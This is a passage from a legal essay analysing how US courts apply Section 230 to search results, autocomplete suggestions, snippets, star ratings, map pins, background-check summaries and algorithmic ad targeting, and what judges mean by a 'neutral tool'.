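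The other phrase, "neutral and objective criteria", has a weaker basis than it seems to. Pisano wrote that Obado himself had alleged that the search engines were neutral, which was enough on a motion to dismiss, but he did not find that they were. Obado had also alleged discriminatory sorting. Pisano responded that "in reality" an algorithm determines the results, but he cited no evidence for this, and there was none to cite because the case ended before discovery.

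The remark is also not enough to support Pisano's conclusion. An algorithm applies whatever criteria its designers choose, and Roommates.com lost its protection because of a filter that was also software.

These objections do not defeat Pisano's decision, because he had already held that Section 230 would protect the companies even if they had manipulated the results. His discussion of neutrality is the least supported part of the opinion, so *Obado* is weak authority for the claim that search rankings are neutral or for a definition of neutrality.

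### Suggested searches

Autocomplete is a harder case than ranking, since a search engine can suggest "Dennis Obado and criminal" even if no web page contains those words. In *Beverly Stayart v. Google Incorporated*, Judge Ann Williams (2013) described the feature, then called Google Suggest. An algorithm tracked all users' queries and suggested the most popular combinations. Someone who typed "chicago" would see "chicago tribune", "chicago bears" and "chicago weather".

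Beverly Stayart, a genealogy researcher and animal-rights advocate in Wisconsin, discovered in 2010 that Google suggested "bev stayart levitra", which includes the name of an erectile dysfunction drug, to people who typed her name. Stayart, who had already sued Yahoo twice, then sued Google. Goldman (2010), in *Beverly Stayart Strikes Again! This Time, Stayart Sues Google*, reported that she anticipated a Section 230 defence in her complaint and argued that the suggestions were Google's own editorial content.

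That was the right question, but no court answered it. Stayart had sued under Wisconsin law for the use of her name in advertising. Judge Lynn Adelman (2011), in *Stayart v. Google Inc*, noted that Section 230 protects search engines from claims over unflattering third-party material, and that Stayart was trying to get around that protection with an advertising claim. Adelman then rejected the claim on its merits, because Stayart had not shown that her name had commercial value or that Google had used it for trade. MPR News' *Wis. woman loses privacy lawsuit against Google* (2013) quotes the sentence that Pisano later borrowed, which comes from that ruling under Wisconsin law.

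Pisano nevertheless wrongly cited *Stayart* as a case in which the plaintiff had failed to get around Section 230. In *Google Not Liable for Suggested Vanity Searches*, Goldman says the *Stayart* court "sidesteps" the statute, although he thinks Section 230 should have been enough to defeat the plaintiff's claims.

The Seventh Circuit affirmed in 2013, also without applying Section 230. Williams held that Stayart had made the phrase a matter of public interest by suing Yahoo over it, and that any link between her name and Google's revenue was incidental. *Stayart* therefore supports the factual point that an autocomplete phrase can come from what other people have typed, but it doesn't support Pisano's conclusion about Section 230.

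There is a reasonable case for that conclusion. If thousands of people typed the same phrase, they supplied the words, and the software selected them. But under *Batzel v. Smith*, it matters whether they sent those words for publication, and people who type a query into a search box do not expect strangers to read it. Pisano did not discuss this difficulty, and Obado does not seem to have raised it. If the software put together a phrase that nobody had typed, the company would have an even weaker claim that someone else had provided it.

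Even if a suggestion were Google's own speech, a defamation claim might still fail. A suggestion most naturally means that other people search for these words together, and if the feature works as Williams described, that is true.

The strongest authority for protecting suggestions is now *Doe 1 v. Twitter*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling. A trafficker had tricked and blackmailed two boys into making sexual images, which later appeared on Twitter in a video. Twitter reviewed the posts, declined to act, and removed them only after nine days, when the Department of Homeland Security intervened. The boys claimed, among other things, that Twitter's search function was defective because it responded to hashtags that traffickers use as signals and because it suggested searches that led users to such material.

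Forrest held that Section 230 barred this claim. Twitter would have to monitor its users' posts to tell the traffickers' hashtags from innocent ones such as #ParisOlympics, and deciding when to block a hashtag is a publisher's decision. It made no difference that Twitter allegedly could block hashtags and sometimes did. The court allowed other claims, including one that Twitter had made such material too hard to report. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in May 2026, leaving it in force without endorsing it (Mealey's, *High Court Won’t Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA*, 2026).

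Unlike *Obado*, *Doe* is binding precedent. But it concerned suggestions that led to unlawful images, and the plaintiffs did not claim that the suggested words were themselves unlawful. Forrest also decided the issue under the second condition, publisher treatment, and did not address who had developed the suggestions. Stayart's question is still open in the Ninth Circuit.

### An excerpt that ran two cases together

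Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found a result from the Texas Advance Sheet, which summarises Texas court opinions. The snippet, reproduced in Goldman's *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US*, contained the words "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N", then an ellipsis, then "Colin O'Kroley v. Pringle". O'Kroley had never been involved in such a case. The Advance Sheet had listed his lawsuit straight after one about child indecency.

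O'Kroley sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion, on theories that ranged from libel to cruel and unusual punishment. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for the Sixth Circuit, affirmed the dismissal of the whole case. But O'Kroley's argument about the snippet was serious. Neither case summary made a false statement about him. The accusation appeared only when a reader saw the two fragments side by side, much as the libel in the Ninth Circuit's example appears only when an editor deletes the word "not".

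Sutton agreed that Google's software had done some automated editing, such as removing spaces and changing the font, but held that this was ordinary publisher's work. He also quoted *Jones*, which said that developing content does not include "the functions of an ordinary search engine". O'Kroley argued that the ellipsis had linked him to a crime, so whoever put it there was responsible for what made the result defamatory. Sutton rejected this because "Google did not add the ellipsis to the text", which was already in the Advance Sheet's preview of the case.

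That answer leaves out the most important case, where the search engine's own software cuts the text between two passages and joins what remains. The example of the missing "not" suggests that the company would lose its protection, because the cut would create an accusation that no source had made. The company could point out that the editor in the example deletes the word to create a libel, whereas snippet software shortens every page the same way and isn't aimed at O'Kroley. It could add that an ellipsis shows readers that text is missing.

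The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. The material contribution test depends on what the service did to the content, and courts have held that good or bad faith does not decide whether a service is protected for other editorial choices. If a search engine keeps its protection even when it ranks pages maliciously, it should not be protected for rewriting a page just because it meant no harm. The point that the ellipsis warns readers is better, but it concerns whether a reasonable reader would see an accusation at all, which is a question of defamation law.

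*O'Kroley* is a published opinion and binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It protects a search engine that copies a misleading fragment, even after the affected person has complained. It does not settle whether a search engine is protected when its software produces the misleading text itself. The AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results are even further from copying.

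### How much weight *Obado* carries

Pisano marked his opinion "not for publication", and one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. Three Third Circuit judges affirmed it in *Obado v. Magedson* on 11 May 2015, without full briefing or argument, because they saw "no substantial question" in the appeal. Their opinion is not binding precedent either. They called Pisano's opinion thorough and, relying mainly on *Green*, agreed with him about the alleged manipulation of results, the missing rebuttals, the refusal to remove posts and the supposed promise. They did not mention neutral criteria, unlawful criteria or autocomplete.

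In *Ripoff Report Gets Easy Section 230 Win In Third Circuit*, Goldman regretted that the judges had dropped much of the detail and had not made the ruling precedential. He believes that only the person who wrote a harmful post should be liable for it, so he had reason to want a fuller, precedential opinion. *Obado*'s ruling on autocomplete remains the view of one trial judge, who relied on a case that decided a different question.

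Goldman, in *Section 230 Once Again Immunizes Google's Search Results*, lists thirteen rulings besides *Obado* that applied Section 230 to ordinary search results between 2006 and 2023. He also reports that in September 2024, in *Metroka v. Pennsylvania State Law Enforcement*, the Third Circuit protected Google over a search result about a woman's arrest. The judges did not mention *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which the same court had recently treated some algorithmic recommendations as the platform's own speech.

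Two trial courts reached the same result in early 2026. In *Richards v. Google*, the owner of a religious website claimed that Google had pushed it down the rankings since 2009 because of alliances with the Vatican and the US government. On 9 February, a federal court in Virginia held that suppressing the site, "even if true", would be protected "editorial decision-making" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier*). The court dismissed the state-law claims even assuming that the ranking was biased, which confirms that the protection of search results does not depend on neutral criteria. The claims also failed for other reasons.

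In *Raymond E. Teague, Jr. v. Google* (District of South Dakota, 2026), a man complained that searches still showed a rape charge that had been dismissed in 2021. He said people had threatened and attacked him because of it. On 17 March, before Google had been served, the judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, among other grounds.

The rulings on search results are unusually consistent, perhaps partly because Green, Obado, O'Kroley and Teague all sued without a lawyer. A lawyer might have pressed a point such as the one in *Batzel*.

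## Star ratings, maps and profiles built from other people's data: Kimzey v. Yelp

A search engine that copies a line from a web page shows words that someone else wrote, but many services also display things that their own software makes from other people's material. A review site turns hundreds of scores into one overall rating, a map service turns an address into a pin, and a data company combines scraps of information into a profile of a person. Courts have protected some of these products and not others.

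### Sarah K's review

Douglas Kimzey ran Redmond Mobile Locksmith, a business near Seattle. In September 2011, a Yelp user identified as Sarah K gave it one star out of five. She wrote that she had locked her keys in her car and that the firm had quoted her $35 for the call and $15 for the lock over the phone. By her account, the technician arrived more than an hour later and tried to charge her $175 for the lock, and she argued him down by 20 per cent. She warned readers to "CALL THIS BUSINESS AT YOUR OWN RISK".

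A year later, "D K. Of Redmond Mobile Locksmith" replied on Yelp that the review was fraudulent, and linked to a nearly identical review of a business with a similar name. Sarah K answered that she had meant Kimzey's firm and had the receipt to prove it. Kimzey then sued Yelp, without a lawyer, for libel, racketeering and violating Washington's consumer protection law.

The trial judge dismissed the case, and a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit affirmed on 12 September 2016. Judge McKeown, who had dissented in *Roommates.com*, wrote the panel's opinion in *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc* (McKeown, 2016). She found Kimzey's complaint hard to follow but identified two theories of how Yelp could be an author.

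One of Kimzey's theories was that Yelp had created the review, possibly by copying it from another website. McKeown noted that he had never specifically alleged that Yelp wrote it. She called "threadbare allegations of fabrication" implausible and held that a plaintiff must state facts suggesting that the service made up content under someone else's identity. Otherwise, any plaintiff could avoid Section 230 by claiming that the service had made up a user's post.

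The rule is sensible, but it is hard on a plaintiff who is right about who wrote a review, because the best evidence is in the service's own records, which a plaintiff normally sees only in discovery. In Kimzey's case, Yelp's records showed that Sarah K had never worked for Yelp or used one of its internet addresses. The copying version of the theory had another weakness, which McKeown did not mention, because a copied review would still have an outside author.

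Kimzey also argued that Yelp had transformed Sarah K's review into its own content by "design[ing] the star image and creat[ing] the color" of the rating, and by publishing the result on Google as an advertisement.

McKeown doubted that one star could be defamatory, since courts have treated ratings as opinion. Even if it could, she wrote, the rating system did "absolutely nothing to enhance the defamatory sting of the message". The sting, or the harmful part of the statement, was the accusation of lateness, rudeness and overcharging, which came entirely from Sarah K.

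Sarah K had also picked the single star herself, which was enough to answer Kimzey's argument. McKeown still addressed Yelp's overall rating for a business, which reduces many users' scores to "a single, aggregate metric". She could not see how this was "anything other than user-generated data" and described the system as a neutral tool operating on voluntary inputs.

It was unclear whether Yelp had done anything more than let Google index its pages. McKeown assumed in Kimzey's favour that Yelp had placed advertisements on Google, but still ruled against him because nothing in Section 230 makes protection depend on how many times a service publishes the same material. She wrote that "proliferation and dissemination of content does not equal creation or development of content." She was describing a service that sends out a review "in essentially the same format", so a service that cut a review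 down to a misleading slogan could not rely on that sentence.

In *Ninth Circuit Criticizes Attempts to Plead Around Section 230*, Goldman welcomed the ruling (a colleague on his blog had represented Yelp) but pointed out a slip in McKeown's statement that a website may lose protection by making "a material contribution to the creation or development of content". The contribution must be to what makes the content unlawful, as her own footnote shows. Without that qualification, adding a coloured star to a page might well count as a material contribution.

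### eBay's stars and a dating questionnaire

McKeown took her view of ratings from *Gentry v. eBay, Inc.* (2002), a California Court of Appeal case. Forgers had signed athletes' names on baseballs and photographs, which dealers sold through eBay. The buyers sued eBay, partly over its system for showing which sellers were trustworthy. Users could leave positive, negative or neutral feedback about one another. eBay put a star beside the name of anyone with enough positive feedback, in a colour that showed how much, and gave some dealers a "Power Sellers" endorsement. The buyers alleged that most of the dealers' positive feedback came from themselves or each other.

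The court held that eBay's star and endorsement were "simply a representation of the amount of such positive information". eBay had not developed what the court called "the underlying misinformation", because it had only compiled lies that the forgers and their associates supplied.

This is convincing for the star but less so for the "Power Sellers" endorsement. That phrase was eBay's own, and eBay awarded the endorsement partly on sales volume, which is not something other users said about a dealer. The court did not separate the endorsement from the star.

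The *Gentry* court treated eBay's own statement that a positive rating was "worth its weight in gold" separately. It rejected the claim over that phrase because the phrase was an opinion, whether or not Section 230 applied. A federal court in California later made the same distinction in *Mazur v. eBay*. It denied Section 230 protection for eBay's own assurance that live bidding was "safe", and distinguished *Gentry* because the communications there were distilled from users' feedback (Goldman, 2008, *eBay Denied 230 Defense for Its Marketing Representations*).

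The Ninth Circuit adopted *Gentry*'s reasoning a year later in *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003), the case of the actress with the fake dating profile. The company had written some of the profile's most embarrassing words, including "looking for a one-night stand," which the prankster picked from a menu. Judge Sidney Thomas held that sorting users' answers into categories did not make the company a developer of the underlying misinformation. The menu offered the same phrase to everyone, and it was false only because the prankster attached it to Carafano. Thomas added that standard answers allowed the site to match and search profiles, which Congress had wanted to encourage.

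Carafano argued that the site did far more than eBay because it asked 62 detailed questions. Judge Thomas called this a difference of degree. The Ninth Circuit withdrew some of the opinion's broader language in 2008 but kept that part. Judge McKeown later called *Carafano* the foundation of her ruling on Yelp's stars.

### Four ratings and what Yelp can do with them

Suppose four customers rate a locksmith 1, 5, 4 and 2. The average is

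(1 + 5 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0

None of the customers typed 3.0, but their four ratings fully determine it, and anyone who can see them can check it. Suppose the 1 is a lie by a rival locksmith. Without it, the average would be 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7, so the lie lowers the business's rating by about 0.7 of a star. Yelp's arithmetic does not lower it any further, which is why McKeown saw only user data. An average is easier to defend in this respect than a paragraph that a language model writes about the same reviews, because nobody can check the paragraph by redoing a sum.

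But review sites do not simply average everything they receive. In general, a site gives each rating a weight and calculates

(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

where each r is a customer's rating and each w is the weight the site gives it. The simple average sets every weight to 1. Hiding a review sets its weight to 0.

If four customers rate a business 5, 4, 2 and 1, its average is 3. If the site hides the 5, the rating drops to 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. If it keeps all four but counts the 1 three times, the rating is 14 ÷ 6, also about 2.3. If it hides the 1 and the 2, the rating rises to 4.5. By varying the weights, the site can produce any figure between the customers' lowest and highest ratings, here 1 and 5, without inventing a review.

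Yelp's software filters out reviews it classifies as unreliable, such as praise planted by an employee or an attack by a competitor. *Albert v. Yelp, Inc* (Tushnet, 2016) describes a California suit in which Yelp said that readers could still find the filtered reviews but that they did not count in the star rating.

In *Levitt v. Yelp*, several small businesses alleged that Yelp manipulated reviews to sell advertising. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said that a sales representative had offered to keep her ratings high by burying bad reviews. She declined to advertise, and two or three days later nine five-star reviews disappeared, cutting her rating from five stars to three. After she signed up, her rating rose to four within days.

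Judge Edward Chen dismissed *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc.* in 2011. He followed *Gentry* in treating the overall rating as user data. He recognized that users had done the manipulating in *Gentry*, while Yelp allegedly did it here, but held that this difference did not matter. Subsection (c)(2) protects only removals made in good faith, and (c)(1) contains no such condition, so he inferred that Congress had left it out on purpose. He also feared that if courts examined Yelp's motives, Yelp would stop filtering fake reviews or would delete every bad review that a business complained about.

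The judge who handled the case before Chen thought that manipulating reviews to sell advertising was not traditional editorial work. On appeal, EFF (2012) filed a brief supporting Chen's view, arguing that Section 230 always protects ratings made from reviews that users write and the service selects.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question. Berzon (2014) affirmed the dismissal in *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* because the conduct the businesses described was not extortion. They had no right to favourable reviews on Yelp, so a threat to remove them was at most hard bargaining. Judge Marsha Berzon expressly left open whether some other claim might cover such conduct. Chen's ruling on Section 230 is therefore one trial judge's decision, although McKeown cited his treatment of the overall rating with approval.

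Chen's argument is strong for the individual reviews, because choosing which of them to publish is what a publisher does. It is weaker for the overall star rating. The court in *Gentry* protected eBay because its stars accurately represented the feedback it had received. If Yelp hides the 5-star review and displays 2.3 instead of 3.0, customers still wrote every review on the page, but Yelp lowered the rating.

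Chen noted that Section 230 would not have protected Yelp if the businesses had sued it for falsely telling the public that it used neutral criteria, because that false statement would have been Yelp's own. The businesses had made a false advertising claim earlier but withdrew it. Section 230 also would not have protected Yelp if it had invented a fifth rating of 1, which would have lowered the average to 2.6.

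### From addresses to map pins

Three years after *Kimzey*, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia considered a less exact way of converting other people's data than averaging star ratings. Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over "scam" locksmiths, who create large numbers of websites claiming to be local businesses. People locked out of their homes want the nearest locksmith, so a false nearby location attracts customers. The plaintiffs alleged that the search companies knowingly flooded their results with these listings so that honest locksmiths would have to buy advertisements to be noticed. They objected most to map pins that showed scammers in places where the scammers had no shop.

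In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019), Chief Judge Merrick Garland began with the easiest case, a search engine that receives a user's location from a phone and shows it as a dot on a map. The plaintiffs conceded that Section 230 protected this. Garland saw no principled difference when the software takes an exact street address from a scammer's website and places a pin there. Although the address may be false, the service has only changed its format.

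The harder question was whether Section 230 also covered pins for locksmiths whose websites gave no address, only a telephone number with Washington's 202 area code and a claim to serve the metropolitan area. The plaintiffs said the software then placed the pin at an arbitrary point within the area. Garland held that Section 230 covered these pins too, because the scammer's information limited where the pin could go and the software was a neutral algorithm that treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. He compared it to Yelp's star ratings, citing *Kimzey*.

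Placing a map pin is not quite comparable to averaging star ratings, because four ratings have only one average, while an area code fits thousands of street corners. Shading the whole metropolitan area would have restated the scammer's claim. A pin on a particular corner indicates that there is a locksmith there, which the scammer had not claimed. Garland attributed the pin's location to showing all results on a map "with the maximum precision possible", but the pin is more precise than the information it was based on.

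Garland wrote in a footnote that the court was not holding that Section 230 protects all information a service derives from third parties, and was not deciding when derived information becomes the service's own. At oral argument, the search companies had claimed that Section 230 would protect them even if they invented locksmiths' addresses. Garland called this a "remarkable suggestion" and rejected it.

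The court did not decide two of the plaintiffs' most promising arguments. They had alleged that the companies altered results by hand to increase profits, but dropped this claim on appeal. They also argued that the software moved the same scammer's pin to suit each searcher's location, but they had not put that in their complaint.

### When the conversion does the harm

Public Data, the company in *Henderson*, ran a website that sold information about people from criminal, driving, voting and other public records. According to the complaint, it sold 50 million searches and reports a year. Robert McBride applied for a job, and the employer ordered a report on him from Public Data. He did not get the job, and he alleged that the report gave a misleading and incomplete account of his criminal history.

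The Fourth Circuit's narrow reading of publisher treatment settled the Section 230 question for only two of the four claims. The other two, which alleged that Public Data failed to ensure its reports were accurate, raised the question of development. *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (Richardson, 2022) held that Section 230 did not bar them at this stage because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Public Data itself provided the improper information.

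In Judge Julius Richardson's account of the allegations, Public Data obtained the official records, stripped out the identifying details of the charges, and substituted "internally created summaries", which the complaint described as "bereft of any detail". Mondaq's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* explains that the court found it plausible that these summaries and omissions had made McBride's record misleading, so that Public Data had contributed materially to what was wrong with it.

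Suppose a court file records that a man was charged with theft and that the prosecutor dropped the charge, and a company summarises this as "theft". The company has made accurate information inaccurate, as the editor in *Roommates.com* did by deleting the word "not" from the message about the stolen artwork. Every summary has to leave things out, and the company would keep its protection if it omitted only the name of the court clerk.

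Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* notes that this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether Section 230 protects background-report websites from credit-reporting claims. Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, called the opinion terrible because he thought it damaged *Zeran*. He was objecting to the court's narrow view of publisher treatment. The part of the opinion about the summaries does not depend on that view and is a fairly ordinary use of the material contribution test.

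In the Northern District of California case *Riganian v. LiveRamp Holdings, Inc*, the alleged harm came from combining the plaintiffs' information. Christine Riganian and Donna Spurgeon said they had never dealt with LiveRamp directly, but that it had tracked what they did online and offline to build "identity profiles" for sale. Mealey's (2025), in *Privacy Suit Against Data Broker Mostly Survives Dismissal Motion*, reported that the suit described a database covering nearly every adult in the United States.

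On 18 July 2025, Judge Jon Tigar let every claim proceed except a request for a declaratory judgment. In a passage Goldman quotes, he held that LiveRamp was the information content provider of the dossiers and that the plaintiffs were asking it "to moderate its own content". MediaPost's *LiveRamp Must Face Privacy Claims, Judge Rules* reports that LiveRamp had complained the suit would "condemn much of what makes targeted advertising work". Even if that is true, it does not show that someone else provided the profiles.

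Tigar's result does not depend on his remark about "shaping" content. The plaintiffs compared the profiles to "cradle-to-grave" files, which they said California's constitutional right to privacy exists to prevent. A single shopping trip or website visit may reveal little, but the plaintiffs alleged that LiveRamp unlawfully collected such facts and combined them. Unlike Yelp's reviewers, they had not volunteered the information.

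### If the data had been accurate

Most of these cases can be sorted by asking whether the plaintiff would still have a complaint if everyone who supplied the data had told the truth and the service had processed it the same way. The harm came from the processing if the plaintiff would, and from the data otherwise. None of the judges framed the cases this way.

| Case | What others supplied | What the service made of it | Would the problem remain if the data were accurate? | Section 230 |
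|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gentry* | Feedback on sellers | Coloured stars | No | Protected |
| *Carafano* | Answers to a questionnaire | A sorted, searchable profile | No | Protected |
| *Kimzey* | Ratings out of five | An average | No | Protected |
| *Marshall's Locksmith* | Exact addresses | Map pins | No | Protected |
| *Marshall's Locksmith* | Area codes and service areas | Map pins | Yes | Protected |
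| *Levitt* (trial court) | Reviews | An average that allegedly left some out on purpose | Yes | Protected |
| *Henderson* | Court records | Misleading summaries | Yes | Not at this stage |
| *Riganian* | Traces of people's activities | Profiles for sale | Yes | Not at this stage |

Garland's ruling on the map pins does not fit with *Henderson*. An honest locksmith who served the whole Washington area and listed a 202 number would also get a pin on a corner where he had no shop, so the false location cannot come from the scammers alone. Garland relied on the algorithm being neutral, but that does not distinguish the cases, because nobody alleged that Public Data had singled McBride out. Its summaries could have misled employers about thousands of people in the same way. The better explanation for Garland's ruling is that the scammers set out to look local and the pins helped them do it. That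 makes the scammers more blameworthy, but it does not mean that they supplied the false location.

*Levitt* is a closer case. A search engine may leave a rebuttal out of its results, and a review site may leave out a review, because the remaining items still mean the same thing. But leaving a fact out of a summary can make the summary false. An overall rating is like a list because the site chooses which reviews to include, and like a summary because readers take the number as the customers' verdict. If the page makes clear which reviews count, 2.3 is an accurate average of them, and Chen's result is right. But if the page presents 2.3 as the average of all four reviews, the site has made a false statement of its own, and *Henderson* is the better guide.

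## What courts mean by a neutral tool

Three judges have described a service's tools or criteria as neutral, and each meant something different. Judge McKeown called Yelp's rating system a neutral tool because reviewers chose their own ratings. Chief Judge Garland called the search companies' map software a neutral algorithm because it treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. Judge Pisano wrote that search engines used "neutral and objective criteria", meaning that nothing unlawful went into the ranking. All three ruled for the service, which can make neutrality look like a test in its own right. The Supreme Court added a fourth idea in 2023, when it described recommendation algorithms as "agnostic" about content.

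### Four meanings of "neutral"

In Garland's sense, a tool is neutral if it applies the same rule to lawful and unlawful content. The Ninth Circuit relied on this idea in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), a suit over YouTube's recommendations of videos by the terrorist group ISIS. *Not like the nine greatest experts on the internet* (Howe, 2023) describes the court's rule as protecting recommendations as long as the algorithm treats the site's content similarly. At oral argument in the Supreme Court (*Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, 2023), Justice Thomas gave the example of software that shows cooking videos to people interested in cooking and ISIS videos to people interested in ISIS. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Eric Schnapper, agreed that YouTube used the same algorithm for everything. If equal treatment were the whole test, a plaintiff would have to show that the service had singled out unlawful content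 for better treatment. The Supreme Court later set the Ninth Circuit's ruling aside without interpreting Section 230.

In McKeown's sense, a tool is neutral if the user decides what to put into it. The *Roommates.com* majority imagined a housing website that lets people write their own rules about which e-mails they receive. Some users might screen out people of a particular race, but Section 230 would still protect the site as long as it did not require discriminatory criteria. On this view, a service risks losing that protection when it supplies the unlawful input or requires users to provide it.

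In Pisano's sense, a tool is neutral if its criteria contain nothing unlawful. Malcolm Stewart, arguing for the US government in *Gonzalez*, gave the example of a job-matching site that disproportionately sends better-paid jobs to white applicants and worse-paid jobs to Black applicants with the same qualifications (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*). The site's rule is illegal even though employers wrote every listing, and even if the software applies it without exception. Roommates.com lost its protection for its search system on this ground.

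The fourth meaning comes from the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that recommending ISIS posts went beyond passive help. Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous court, answered that the algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content", because they matched any content with whoever was likely to view it. He meant that the companies had no preference for ISIS, not that the software ignored what posts contained. He acknowledged that it sorted them partly by information in the posts themselves.

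*Taamneh* is weak authority on Section 230 because the Court was deciding whether the companies had culpably taken part in an attack, and its description of the algorithms rested on the plaintiffs' allegations. Cernavskis (2025), in *Immunizing the Algorithm Only as Much as It Needs*, criticises the Court for ignoring the differences between algorithms and argues that judges should examine each tool separately.

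A tool can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. Roommates.com's filter applied the same rules to every subscriber, but the rules used sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. A feed that demotes every political post treats lawful and unlawful posts alike, and its criterion is legal, but its designers are not agnostic about politics. If courts required services to be agnostic, a company that demoted abusive posts would lose its protection, which is the result Congress passed Section 230 to prevent.

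### A feed that ranks by predicted engagement

Suppose a social media company's software has to rank two new posts, a recipe and a post that falsely accuses a named nurse of stealing from patients. The software estimates the chance that a visitor will like, share or comment on each post, and puts the post with the higher estimate first. The estimate is 0.02 for the recipe and 0.06 for the accusation, so the accusation appears first.

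If the scores are the same for every visitor, all 1,000 people who open the feed see the accusation first. The company can expect 1,000 × 0.06 = 60 reactions. If it had tossed a coin for each visitor to choose which post came first, it could have expected 500 × 0.06 + 500 × 0.02 = 40.

The software is neutral in all four senses. It scores the accusation and the recipe by the same rule, the accuser chose the words, defamation law does not forbid ranking posts by popularity, and nobody at the company prefers accusations to recipes. Yet the accusation always ranks higher, because people react more to false accusations. When judges call a ranking system neutral, they are describing its rule, which can still put false accusations first.

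The company could put the recipe first by multiplying the accusation's score by anything less than one third, since 0.06 × 1/3 = 0.02. But it would first have to recognise the accusation as unlawful, and it would then no longer be applying the same rule to both posts. The Ninth Circuit considered a very similar pair of posts, a curry recipe and a false story about an ethnic minority, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), and protected Meta.

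As in *Obado*, moving the accusation up the page does not make it more false. This is a better reason to protect the feed than that it treats both posts alike.

The answer may change if the law forbids the result itself. Suppose the same software estimates a 0.06 probability that a man will click on a life insurance advertisement and a 0.02 probability that a woman will, and therefore shows the advertisement only to men. The software still applies the rule "highest score first", but it uses sex to decide who sees the advertisement.

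### Choosing an audience by sex, age or family

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, was looking for a home in New York in 2018 and 2019. She alleged that when she and a white friend sat side by side and searched Facebook's Marketplace with the same criteria, the friend saw more housing ads, in better locations. Vargas and others sued under housing discrimination laws, blaming the tools Facebook gave advertisers.

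Facebook had sorted its users into categories it created, such as sex, number of children and location. Advertisers could include or exclude whole categories with drop-down menus and toggle buttons. The trial judge, William Orrick, dismissed the case. He called the tools neutral because their use was "neither mandated nor inherently discriminatory", according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options*. By then, Facebook had withdrawn the options that let housing advertisers target people by protected traits.

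In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges treated Facebook as a co-developer of the content at the pleading stage. The third dissented only on whether the plaintiffs had shown an injury. Facebook gave three reasons why it differed from Roommates.com.

Facebook had not required users to declare all the traits in question. The majority replied that it did require age and gender, and that its software inferred the rest from users' online activity. In that respect Facebook was more of a developer than Roommates.com, because it could reveal a trait the user never meant to disclose.

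Facebook also pointed out that no advertiser had to exclude anyone. The judges called this distinction weak at most, since a Roommates.com subscriber could also choose an option that excluded nobody. This is their least convincing answer, because Roommates.com required subscribers to reveal protected traits and state a preference about them, while a landlord on Facebook could ignore the menu. The Roommates.com court had said that a housing site keeps its protection if it does not require discriminatory criteria.

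Finally, Facebook argued that the tools were neutral because it offered them to every kind of advertiser, most of whom could use them lawfully. The judges accepted that this distinguished the case to some extent. But Facebook had allegedly promoted the tools with success stories from a housing developer, an estate agency and a mortgage lender. The judges held that a "patently discriminatory" tool which Facebook knowingly offered to housing advertisers in particular was not neutral just because others could use it too.

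That last answer matters most. The wording of the housing advertisements was lawful, and the alleged wrong was that some people were kept from seeing them. Facebook had supplied the categories, decided who belonged in each and sold the result to landlords. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. In *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, Goldman expects the ruling's principle to reach other heavily regulated industries, such as banking.

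In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal of Samantha Liapes's case and held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook against her claims as pleaded. Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. One ad went only to men aged 30 to 49. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law that forbids businesses to discriminate. The opinion describes three tools, each giving Facebook a larger role than the last in deciding who sees an ad.

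- With Audience Selection, advertisers had to set an age range, a gender and a location. The default was everyone aged 18 or over, but Facebook's training material encouraged advertisers to narrow it and gave the example of choosing to "reach women and exclude men".
- With Lookalike Audiences, an advertiser supplied a list of sample customers, and Facebook found similar people, using age and gender to do so.
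- The delivery algorithm chose who would actually see an advertisement. If an advertiser selected 500,000 people but paid for only 50,000 showings, Facebook picked the recipients. It allegedly relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had restricted neither.

The case against Facebook is strongest for the delivery algorithm. According to the complaint, an advertiser who wanted to reach everyone could still reach mostly men, so no third party chose to discriminate. For Audience Selection, Facebook could at least argue that the insurer chose to exclude women. The court did not need to separate the tools, because it found enough in the complaint to reject the defence for all of them.

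McKeown had observed that Yelp's stars did "absolutely nothing to enhance" the sting of a review. The California judges went too far when they turned this description into a requirement for neutral systems. The usual test requires a material contribution, so a trivial one would not count as development.

Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, calls the result shocking, partly because insurers routinely price life insurance by age and gender. That practice may be a good defence to the discrimination claim, but it has little bearing on who developed the targeting.

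### Asking scammers to advertise

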